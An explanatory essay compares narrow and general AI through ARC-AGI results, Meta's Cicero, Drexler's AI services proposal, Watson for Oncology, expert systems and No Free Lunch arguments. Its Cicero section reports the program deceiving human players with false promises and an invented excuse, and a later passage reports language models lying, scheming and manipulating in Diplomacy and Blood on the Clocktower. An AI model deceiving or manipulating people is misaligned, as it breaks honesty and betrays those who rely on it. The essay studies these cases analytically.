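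Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% when its reasoning was kept and 70.3% in the standard set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. The best contest entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the same team had led earlier in the year with a small open language model that plays by writing and running code, so the later entry also seems to be a general-purpose model adapted to the games.

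The foundation doesn't accept every kind of help. If someone wraps a model in software designed for these games, known as a harness, part of the intelligence may come from the person who designed it. With one hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software that is made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use, such as letting a model keep its reasoning.

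That seems a sensible rule, but harnesses differ a lot in how much they contribute. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes the model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The harness doesn't give the model the rules of any game. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. Within two months GPT-6 Astra was turning games into logical rules without such a harness.

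### Whether a high score shows generality

Whether a system like TRM has the ability that Chollet wanted to measure depends on whether we count the training program as part of the system. The trained network can't learn anything new on its own, but with its training program it can learn a new rule from a few examples, as the test requires. This ability to learn is still narrow, because the rule has to be about grids.

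Chollet's definition can accommodate this because it takes into account the range of tasks a system can learn. ARC tasks are all of one kind, so an ARC score doesn't measure that range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The small networks are good evidence for this. People solve ARC puzzles with an ability that also lets them learn to cook or drive, but TRM solves some of them without it. The designers had tried to avoid the common mistake of inferring what a task requires from how people do it, but to some extent they repeated it. The inventors of Winograd schemas had made much the same mistake.

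A system may get the right answer without having learned the rule. For instance, a program could solve our example by moving the red cell down one row, but this would fail in a taller grid. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether systems can reuse a rule on closely related puzzles.

General-purpose models raise a different doubt, since they may have practised on similar puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on thousands like them. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training covered a subject, which is less true of people. If so, companies can still improve a model's skill at ARC by training it on more puzzles of that kind.

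Some evidence from Opus 5 fits that view. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this looks like training on a particular genre of game, but the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

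The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses each version of the test to look for abilities that machines still lack, which a low score can reveal, and doesn't claim that a perfect score proves general intelligence. This is a reasonable way to use the test, but no version can show that a machine has general intelligence, because a machine with a high score may still lack other abilities. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

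## Systems assembled from specialised parts: Cicero and Drexler's AI services

Many narrow systems, such as AlphaGeometry and Waymo's driving software, consist of parts that do different things. Perhaps engineers could join enough specialised systems to do everything for which people use general intelligence. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would develop in roughly this way. Meta's 2022 program Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, was a smaller test of what specialised parts can do together.

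### How Cicero plays

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power just before the First World War. They compete for supply centres on a map, and a player who controls more than half of them wins. A unit usually needs support from another unit to take a defended province. That support can come from another player's unit, so allies are useful. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their moves at once, without having to keep any promises they made.

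Good Diplomacy players persuade others, judge whom to trust, and choose the right moment to betray them. That seems to require general intelligence much more than chess does. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that AlphaZero's method of learning by self-play doesn't carry over well. In a game with allies, copies of a program can settle on habits that suit one another but baffle people. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even when no messages were allowed.

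Meta therefore started from records of games that people had played online. About 40,000 of these included messages, almost 13 million in all. Cicero has three main parts:

- A planner predicts what every player will do and chooses Cicero's moves.
- A dialogue model writes the messages. It is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on text from the internet and then on messages from the game.
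- Filters discard bad messages before Cicero sends them.

The planner gives the dialogue model an "intent", a list of the moves that Cicero plans to make and the moves it is trying to get the other player to make. Meta used another model to label each message in the records with the moves it implied. The dialogue model learned from these examples to write messages that fit a given intent, so it doesn't have to work out which moves are good.

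In one example, Cicero plays Austria and negotiates with Italy:

1. The planner decides to move the army in Vienna to Bohemia, with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia.
2. The dialogue model turns this intent into a message that suggests working together and asks Italy for the support.
3. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.
4. The planner runs again, as it does whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.
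5. The dialogue model writes several possible replies, and the filters remove the bad ones.
6. Cicero replies that it has ordered its army in Serbia to support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

When the time for negotiation runs out, Cicero plays its latest plan.

To predict a player's moves, the planner considers both what people usually do in such a position and what would benefit that player. The probability of a move *a* is proportional to

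*h*(*a*) × e^(*v*(*a*)/λ)

Here *h*(*a*) is the probability that a person would make the move, according to a model that imitates people and takes the conversation into account. *v*(*a*) is how good the move is for the player, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habits. Suppose England has sent a friendly message, so the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ = 0.1 it is 40%, and with λ = 0.02 it is 97%. The planner repeats the calculation many times for all the players, because each player's best move depends on what the others do.

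This method lets Cicero respond to what people write without assuming it is true. In another example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and pulls back its forces. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because withdrawing them would leave France too vulnerable.

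The filters catch several kinds of mistake. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. In a small test, they caught 83% of it. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the planned moves. Another estimates how each message would affect the other players' moves and discards those that would hurt Cicero, such as one that tells Germany where Cicero is about to attack.

Connecting the parts improved the messages. Experts judged 62% of the messages from a plain language model to be consistent with the position on the board. For a model that also received information about the board and Cicero's plans, the figure was 87%, even before filtering.

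### How well it played

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling the other players which games included a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five.

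These games were fast, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes and that slower games would be harder for it.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, this time with people who knew they were playing against a program. Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if they had played only as well as the people. Cicero also did better than people who played the same power. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people finished with 1.0, though as Italy the two were almost equal.

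Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to this success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could exchange messages. The most useful kind of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may matter more in games with people, but Cicero wasn't very persuasive there either. The researchers asked people for their planned moves before each negotiation, then checked whether they switched to a move that another player had suggested.

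| In the 24 games with people | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to persuade a person that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages to people that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that people thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero's strength was mostly in its moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a related program, Diplodocus, which played without messages. Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. So Cicero is good evidence that a narrow system can win at Diplomacy, but much weaker evidence that one can negotiate as well as people do.

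### How Cicero misled people

Lying is a normal part of Diplomacy, but Meta tried to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Meta matched Cicero's messages to the moves Cicero planned at the time. The model that labelled messages with moves learned only from situations where players seemed to be telling the truth.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found several cases in which Cicero misled people anyway. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its plans, because it had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise to England. Another time, after a technical fault kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player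 that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The table suggests that Cicero broke its word less often than people did. But only about half of the broken commitments that Wongkamjan and colleagues' software flagged were real, and the software couldn't detect when a player betrayed a general promise of alliance. Cicero may well have lied less often than people but still lied at the most important moments.

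Cicero's design helps to explain this. When it chooses its final moves, it gives only a little weight to whether they fit the conversation. It also filters out messages that would reveal a planned attack, which may leave friendlier messages to the victim as the best ones available. The planner has no information about phone calls, so the remark about a girlfriend presumably came from the dialogue model, which had learned to write like a human player. The parts deceived people in combination, though Meta built none of them for that purpose.

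### General-purpose models at Diplomacy

General-purpose models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in words, lists the legal moves, and passes messages between models. In its tests, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small language model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 did best. But 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

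Instructions made a big difference. Small models often left their units in place, so the researchers told them forcefully to attack. Devstral-Small then won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

The models also lied and schemed without any training for the game. When the media company Every launched a contest of this kind in 2025, it reported that o3 manipulated other models while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret group has to mislead everyone else. The models carried out elaborate bluffs together, though he saw limits in their long-term strategy.

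Duffy and colleagues' models played only against other models, so the results don't show whether any of them would beat Cicero or a good human player. The closest comparison comes from *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a language model given extra training to play Diplomacy without messages. In one test against specialised programs, the model won 22.3% of its games, whereas seven equal players would each win at most 14.3%. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) moves further from Cicero's design by training a single language model to negotiate, with no separate part for strategy.

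### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very advanced AI could be a collection of services, an idea he called Comprehensive AI Services. He was challenging the common assumption that it would be a single agent with goals of its own. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, as a translation program does. People could automate one task after another in this way until services covered practically everything a general agent could do.

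No fixed set of services could cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Drexler answers that developing new services is also a service. Suppose a vineyard wants a program that detects a new leaf disease in photographs. One service could find out what the owner needs, others could collect photographs, choose a network design and train the network, and another could test the result. The vineyard would get a narrow program, and none of the services that built it would have to be good at anything beyond its own step. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that the "comprehensive" in the name "does the work of the G in AGI".

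Drexler expected AI to develop this way because AI comes from research and development, which consists largely of narrow technical tasks. By 2018, AI systems could beat people at designing some neural networks and at choosing the settings for training them. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

Drexler also thought that a general agent would have little to offer if services could do the same tasks. Scott Alexander illustrated this with physical abilities in *Book Review* (2019). Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build cars, cranes and guns separately. Alexander thought they could also build mental abilities separately.

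Drexler's favourite example of a safe service was translation. An ideal translation system would know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, because this knowledge would improve its translations. But it would still only translate text. Drexler concluded that a system could be superhuman and know almost everything without being an agent.

Drexler gave other reasons for thinking services would be safer. Separate systems can compete and check each other's work, and people can choose between the plans they suggest. If someone built a dangerous agent, people would already have very capable services to help contain it. But his report also warns that services could empower criminals, make products more addictive, and make dangerous agents easier to build.

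### Objections and replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo used his own comments as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. It isn't clear how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have separate parts, but he doubted that people could define what each part does and still compete with a system that learned its own structure.

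Drexler argues that even high-level design work consists of distinct subtasks, which is true of much engineering. A bridge needs a survey, a load calculation and a budget, and different people usually do them. But when people decide how the parts of a system communicate, they can limit what it does, as Cicero shows. Its intents were lists of moves, so the planner couldn't make the dialogue model ask a question, explain a decision or reveal a secret at the right moment. The planner also didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. These limits may partly explain why Cicero was less persuasive than people. Bakhtin and colleagues had considered richer intents, but these would have been harder to label and harder for the planner to choose.

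Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build one system that has them all, especially if it can learn new tasks quickly. In his talk, Drexler replied to a similar question by distinguishing general learning from universal competence. He expected general learning algorithms, but saw no reason to train one system on organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. The same algorithm could produce a separate system for each.

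Alexander raised the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which they seem to get from understanding thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such a task might take a system with a fairly complete model of the world that can reason across subjects and learn as it goes, but replied that this system would still be a service and needn't be an agent. His argument about safety may therefore still hold, but he has given up the idea that each part can be narrow.

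Others doubted that AI would remain a set of services. Many readers of a draft of Alexander's review brought up an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, which argues that AI tools are likely to turn into agents. One possible reason is speed. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep her, and may end up with one combined system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. Another possible reason is that intelligence may work better with some agency. People choose which books to read and whose advice to ask for, and Alexander wondered whether AI systems that make such choices would eventually outperform those that don't.

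Drexler replied to the first point that decision makers don't want to give up power, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to choose between the options an AI gives them. He didn't object to agents with bounded tasks, such as self-driving cars. I find the reply about power only partly convincing, because a chief executive who wants to keep control may lose to a competitor who delegates more. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that combining services into a system with an unbounded goal would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than the others.

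Finally, an overseer has to choose and combine the services. If a task takes five steps and any of 100 services could do each one, there are 100^5, or ten billion, possible sequences. That is too many to try, so the overseer needs to understand the task and what each service is good for. Ngo thought this would take broad knowledge of the world and long-term planning, which would make the overseer look like a general agent. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. In that case, the disagreement is again about how well such work can be divided.

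### General-purpose parts

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. The models that followed fit his picture in some ways. People mostly use them for specific tasks, such as translating a letter or fixing a program, and AI helps build other AI, as Gemini did with AlphaProof.

But the parts turned out to be much less specialised than Drexler had expected. One language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted this in 2023, and added that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of systems with defined roles. He also pointed out that generality makes it easier to adapt a model to a particular task.

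Some later specialised systems, including the translation system Qwen-MT-Lumen and part of Waymo's driving software, started out as general-purpose models. An assembly can now also consist of several copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions, as in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, where Devstral-Small played six of the seven powers at once. The copies in such an assembly differ only in their instructions, so each could do the others' work.

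Ngo's prediction about shared abilities has therefore held up better than Drexler's expectation of specialised parts. The argument about safety is harder to settle. A translation service built on a general-purpose model may still do nothing except translate, as Drexler said, but its makers now have to keep it to that task, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Checking each part separately also isn't enough, as Cicero's false promise to England shows. The promise is a small example of how risky behaviour can emerge from combinations of services, which Ngo, summarising the proposal, says is a problem for safety researchers to study.

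### Whether an assembly of narrow parts is still narrow

Cicero is narrow even though it can plan, write English and judge its own messages. Meta built all its parts to play Diplomacy, and together they can't do anything else. Joining parts can make a system better at its task without enabling it to do new ones.

A phone with a chess program, a translator and a map can do more tasks than any one of those programs, but each program is still narrow. An owner planning a holiday in Japan supplies the broad understanding herself when she decides what to look up on the map and which sentences to translate. Software that chose the right program for each request would take over some of this work, but it would still fail at any task for which nobody had written a program.

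Drexler's full proposal is different because it includes a service that develops new services. If that service worked for nearly every task, the whole system could learn nearly anything, which is what general intelligence means. Drexler agreed and called it a general kind of artificial intelligence. A system can be general even if its parts are narrow. Ngo remarked that each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, which fits McDermott's view that intelligence is made up of unintelligent steps.

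So even if Drexler had been right about the parts, his proposal would have shown that general intelligence can belong to a collection of systems instead of a single agent, not that narrow AI can do everything. The more easily the collection learned, the more general intelligence it would have. By Chollet's measure, a vineyard worker who can recognise a new leaf disease after seeing five sick plants has more general intelligence than an assembly of services that needs 50,000 labelled photographs to do the same.

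## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Detecting leaf disease in photographs suits a narrow program because every photograph shows a leaf, an expert can check the answers, and a mistake loses the vineyard only a few plants. The other tasks given to narrow systems differ in all these respects.

| Task | Measure of success | How bounded the situations are | Source of training data | Cost of a rare error | Remaining human help | Do general-purpose models now do better? |
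|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Wins | Exact rules | Mostly self-play | A lost game | None | No, at chess |
| Predictions from records | What happened later | A fixed list of facts | Past cases | A wrong diagnosis or a needless stay in jail | People record the facts and can overrule | No good comparison |
| Breast screening | Cancers found and missed | One kind of image | Past mammograms | A missed cancer | A radiologist reads every scan | No good comparison |
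| Translation | Human ratings | Almost any text | Human translations and other text | Anything from an odd phrase to a serious misunderstanding | Correction, where quality matters | Mostly yes |
| City driving | Crashes per mile | Mapped streets, but unpredictable events | Real and simulated drives | Injury or death | Remote advice | No |
| Olympiad geometry | Correct proofs | A formal language | Generated theorems | Lost marks | Translating the problem | Yes, across the whole olympiad |
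| ARC puzzles | Exact answers | Small coloured grids, but new rules | Public puzzles and altered copies | A lost point | None | Yes, compared with networks trained from scratch |
| Diplomacy | Share of the board | Exact rules, but free conversation | Human games and self-play | A lost game | None | Unknown |

General-purpose models have done best in translation and mathematics, where they can learn a great deal from text. They are still far behind specialised chess programs, which can examine millions of positions a second.

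### Conditions for success

A clear measure of success lets a program practise without human guidance. AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because the rules determine who has won. No such rule exists for translation, since most sentences have several good translations. Narrow systems learned to translate from examples of human work, so they can succeed at a task without an exact score. A bad score can do a lot of harm, though, as it did when developers trained a translation model to get high scores from automatic judges.

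A limited range of situations also helps. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, even though city streets are much less predictable than a chessboard. But Waymo limited the situations its cars faced by choosing and mapping the streets, and the cars did badly with school buses and construction zones. Exact rules don't guarantee success either. The Go program KataGo plays on a small board with simple rules, yet it loses to a trap that a decent amateur would notice.

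It probably matters more whether new situations resemble those in the training distribution, the range of situations in the data a system learned from. Go has so many possible positions that a program can train on only a tiny fraction of them, and an opponent can look for positions it hasn't trained on.

Large amounts of data seem less essential. AlphaGeometry was trained on 100 million theorems, but CompressARC had only the puzzle it was solving, and Dawes's equal-weight formulas needed hardly any past cases. The latter two worked because the answers followed simple patterns. A task with few examples and no simple pattern would be much harder.

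The harm an error could do affects whether people will let a system work alone, but not how good the system is. Meta could enter Cicero in a Diplomacy league because the worst outcome was a lost game. When a mistake can kill someone, people usually stay involved, as radiologists do in breast screening. The program that checks retinas for diabetic eye disease does work alone, but it had to pass a trial first.

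These cases aren't a fair sample of narrow AI. People remember Deep Blue and AlphaGo because they won, and forget most of the programs that never worked. Deep Blue still shows that chess doesn't require general intelligence, but we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often a new narrow system will succeed.

Old predictions have the same problem. Bar-Hillel's example of the pen is famous partly because he turned out to be wrong, and few people collect sceptical forecasts that came true. The most quoted optimists weren't typical either. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, described in Muehlhauser (2016), about 42% thought a computer with the intelligence of an adult was more than 50 years away.

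### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is one of the best-documented failures. Doctors entered a cancer patient's details, and the program marked possible treatments green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* presents an investigation by the medical news site STAT from three years after IBM began selling the system.

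Watson's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, although IBM's sales staff had promised that it could find new approaches to treatment in huge amounts of medical data. The doctors specified which treatments they preferred for each kind of patient. In one training session, three specialists had to decide, with very little evidence, what to recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy.

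Goldberg's formulas for imitating psychologists showed that copying experts can work. But Goldberg could check his formulas against the patients' real diagnoses, while Watson's training took no account of whether patients survived. Watson therefore could not learn that a treatment its trainers preferred was a bad one.

The published studies didn't fill this gap, because most only measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. The rate was about 33% in a Danish study, and the hospital then decided not to buy the system. Elsewhere, it was as high as 96% for some cancers. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. The doctors' choice was one of Watson's green treatments in 52.7% of cases. In the eight studies that also counted orange treatments, the figure was 81.5%.

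Neither figure shows whether Watson gave good advice, because the doctors could have been wrong whether or not they agreed with it.

Watson was also hard to keep up to date. Nearly six years of work had covered only seven types of cancer, and one research presentation could change the treatment of advanced lung cancer worldwide within a week. After such a change, the trainers had to add new literature and new cases.

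Fortune (2018) later reported on internal IBM documents that mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". None of these recommendations harmed a patient, and IBM said the report was neither accurate nor timely. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents attributed the problem to poor training on a few hypothetical cases instead of data from real patients.

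Another Watson project, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, cost $60 million before the hospital shelved it. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that the medical records were full of abbreviations and errors, which made them very hard for a machine to read. She also lacked data, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many for finding small groups that respond differently to a drug. The project also faced allegations of overspending and mismanagement, so the technology may not have been the only problem.

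None of this shows that recommending cancer treatments requires general intelligence. A narrow system that learned from the results of many more patients might do much better than Watson.

### Expert systems

Narrow AI had an earlier period of high hopes in the 1980s, with expert systems. These programs apply rules that people write down with the help of experts.

One of the most successful was R1, later called XCON, which checked customers' orders for VAX computers and worked out how the parts should fit together. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives an example of its rules. Roughly, if the program is placing a certain kind of module in a box and has chosen which one to try, and some further conditions hold, it should check whether there is enough panel space.

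The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had failed three times to automate this work with ordinary programming. It nearly cancelled R1 three times because the prototype kept making mistakes. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the system had grown from about 750 rules to 3,500 and could handle over 97% of orders for one line of VAX computers. It was expensive to maintain, but Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that it was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986.

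MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, was just as impressive in tests. John McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists when they worked under the same conditions. But nobody put it into regular use. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually don't recognise their own limits.

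If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs separate treatment. MYCIN had rules that connected symptoms, bacteria and drugs, but no information about how a disease affects the body. A doctor would notice the problem at once, so McCarthy thought the program worked reasonably well if its user had common sense.

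XCON had an easier task in this respect because Digital could list every part it sold, whereas nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a patient. People also reported XCON's mistakes, and a particular employee was responsible for correcting each type.

Melanie Mitchell (2021) explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that experts rely on common sense they aren't aware of, so they leave it out of the rules for expert systems. By the late 1980s, disappointment with expert systems and other projects had led to an "AI winter", when funding dried up. Muehlhauser thinks the earlier excitement had mostly been about useful narrow programs, not human-level AI. So people can also expect too much of AI that they know is narrow.

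### The No Free Lunch theorems

Researchers also disagree about whether specialised systems should, in principle, do better than general ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that they should. One of the paper's main examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The researchers doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match a specialist at either task.

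Part of their argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Suppose a program has to label four objects "yes" or "no". It has seen the correct labels for three of them and has to guess the fourth. If every possible way of labelling the four is equally likely, the fourth label is "yes" half the time, whatever the first three were. The program will therefore be right half the time, no matter how it learns. With more objects, too, every learning method gets 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible problems of this kind.

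Goldfeder and colleagues correctly conclude that no single method can be best at everything, and that a successful method has to suit its problem. But it doesn't follow that narrow systems will beat broad ones at the tasks people care about, because the no-free-lunch theorem behind this conclusion gives equal weight to every possible problem, and in nearly all of them the labels are random noise.

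Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print "yes" a million times, but producing a random list usually takes a program about as long as the list. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

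Real data usually contain patterns, so they can be compressed a lot. Data from very different fields seem to share a kind of simplicity that neural networks are good at finding. In one experiment, researchers turned tables of numbers, including data on airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still learned to make useful predictions from them.

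There is a similar theorem for search. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods do equally well on average. When the task is to find the highest point in a landscape, the theorem applies to a set of landscapes only if they are all equally likely and shuffling the heights among the locations always produces another landscape in the set. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because the ground next to a high point is usually high too, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

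In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorems are no reason to think all problems are equally likely. But he points out that showing they aren't equally likely doesn't tell us which method to use. He also objects to attempts to refute the theorems with ideas like Kolmogorov complexity, because these attempts assume that some problems are more likely than others. This objection applies less to Goldblum and colleagues, who support their assumption about real data with experiments.

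The No Free Lunch theorems are about methods of learning. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, Go and shogi. Someone who has found a good method still has to decide whether to train one system on every task or a separate system for each.

### Other arguments for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues make two arguments that bear more directly on this choice. The first is that resources are limited, so a system that has to cover many tasks can devote less to each. The second is negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another. Some large models reduce this problem by using different parts of the network for different inputs. The researchers reasonably count this as specialisation, but it happens within a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show that people should build separate systems.

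*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) focuses more on security. To become general, a model has to train on huge amounts of varied web data, and that variety makes it harder to spot private information or examples planted to corrupt the model. A model that accepts long and varied instructions also gives attackers more ways to get around its safety rules.

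Engineers commonly divide a complex system into modules with limited jobs. They can then test each module separately and give it only the access it needs. For example, a program that only translates messages doesn't need access to the user's camera. Without that access, an attacker who takes control of the program can do less damage.

These seem good reasons to limit what a system can do, even if a general-purpose model would do the task slightly better. But narrow systems aren't automatically secure. KataGo only plays Go, and attackers still found a way to beat it. A specialist built from a general-purpose model may also have been exposed to corrupted data during its original training.

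### Stein's paradox and the bitter lesson

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss Stein's paradox, a statistical argument against their own position. When we estimate three or more unrelated quantities, we can get a lower total error by estimating them together than by estimating each one separately.

Suppose we measure four things that have nothing to do with each other, such as a rainfall, a wage, a weight and a distance. We write each one as its difference from some earlier guess, in units that make the typical measurement error 1. One way to combine them is to multiply every measurement by

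1 − (*n* − 2)/*S*

where *n* is the number of quantities and *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. If the measurements are 2, 1, −1 and 2, then *S* = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the formula gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Every estimate therefore moves 20% closer to the earlier guess.

| Quantity | True value | Measurement | Squared error | Combined estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
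| Wage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Weight | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Distance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 1.20 |

These numbers are invented, and with other measurements the total could go up. But if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the combined method is better on average whatever the true values are. With four quantities, the average total is 4 for separate estimates and always less for combined ones, falling to 2 if the earlier guesses were exactly right.

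The paradox gives only limited support to general-purpose systems, because it concerns the *total* error. In the table, the estimates of the wage and the distance got worse. The combined method is not guaranteed to give a better estimate to someone who cares only about the distance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the argument ignores the computing required and assumes that all the data are safe to use.

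In practice, learning several tasks together can help much more than this, because real tasks often have something in common. For example, broad training seems to have helped Gemini with Bhojpuri. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones. Learning chess and Bhojpuri together would probably help much less.

Another argument for generality comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. Translation fits this pattern, since systems that learned from large amounts of text did far better than systems that relied on facts people had written down.

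Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton's bitter lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts how they fold, but the program may still do better if it learns only about proteins. AlphaZero supports their distinction. It learned chess without human games or advice, as Sutton would expect, but the trained program was still specialised. The bitter lesson is therefore a better argument against hand-written rules than against narrow AI.

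Specialised systems are still better at chess, while broadly trained systems are now better at translation and mathematics, so neither side's theory fits every case. Which kind does better probably depends on how much a task has in common with others, and on whether a special method such as fast search gives the specialised system an advantage that more knowledge can't make up for.

### Whether people are general

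Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general. Evolution made people good at the tasks they needed for survival, but they are poor at many others. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

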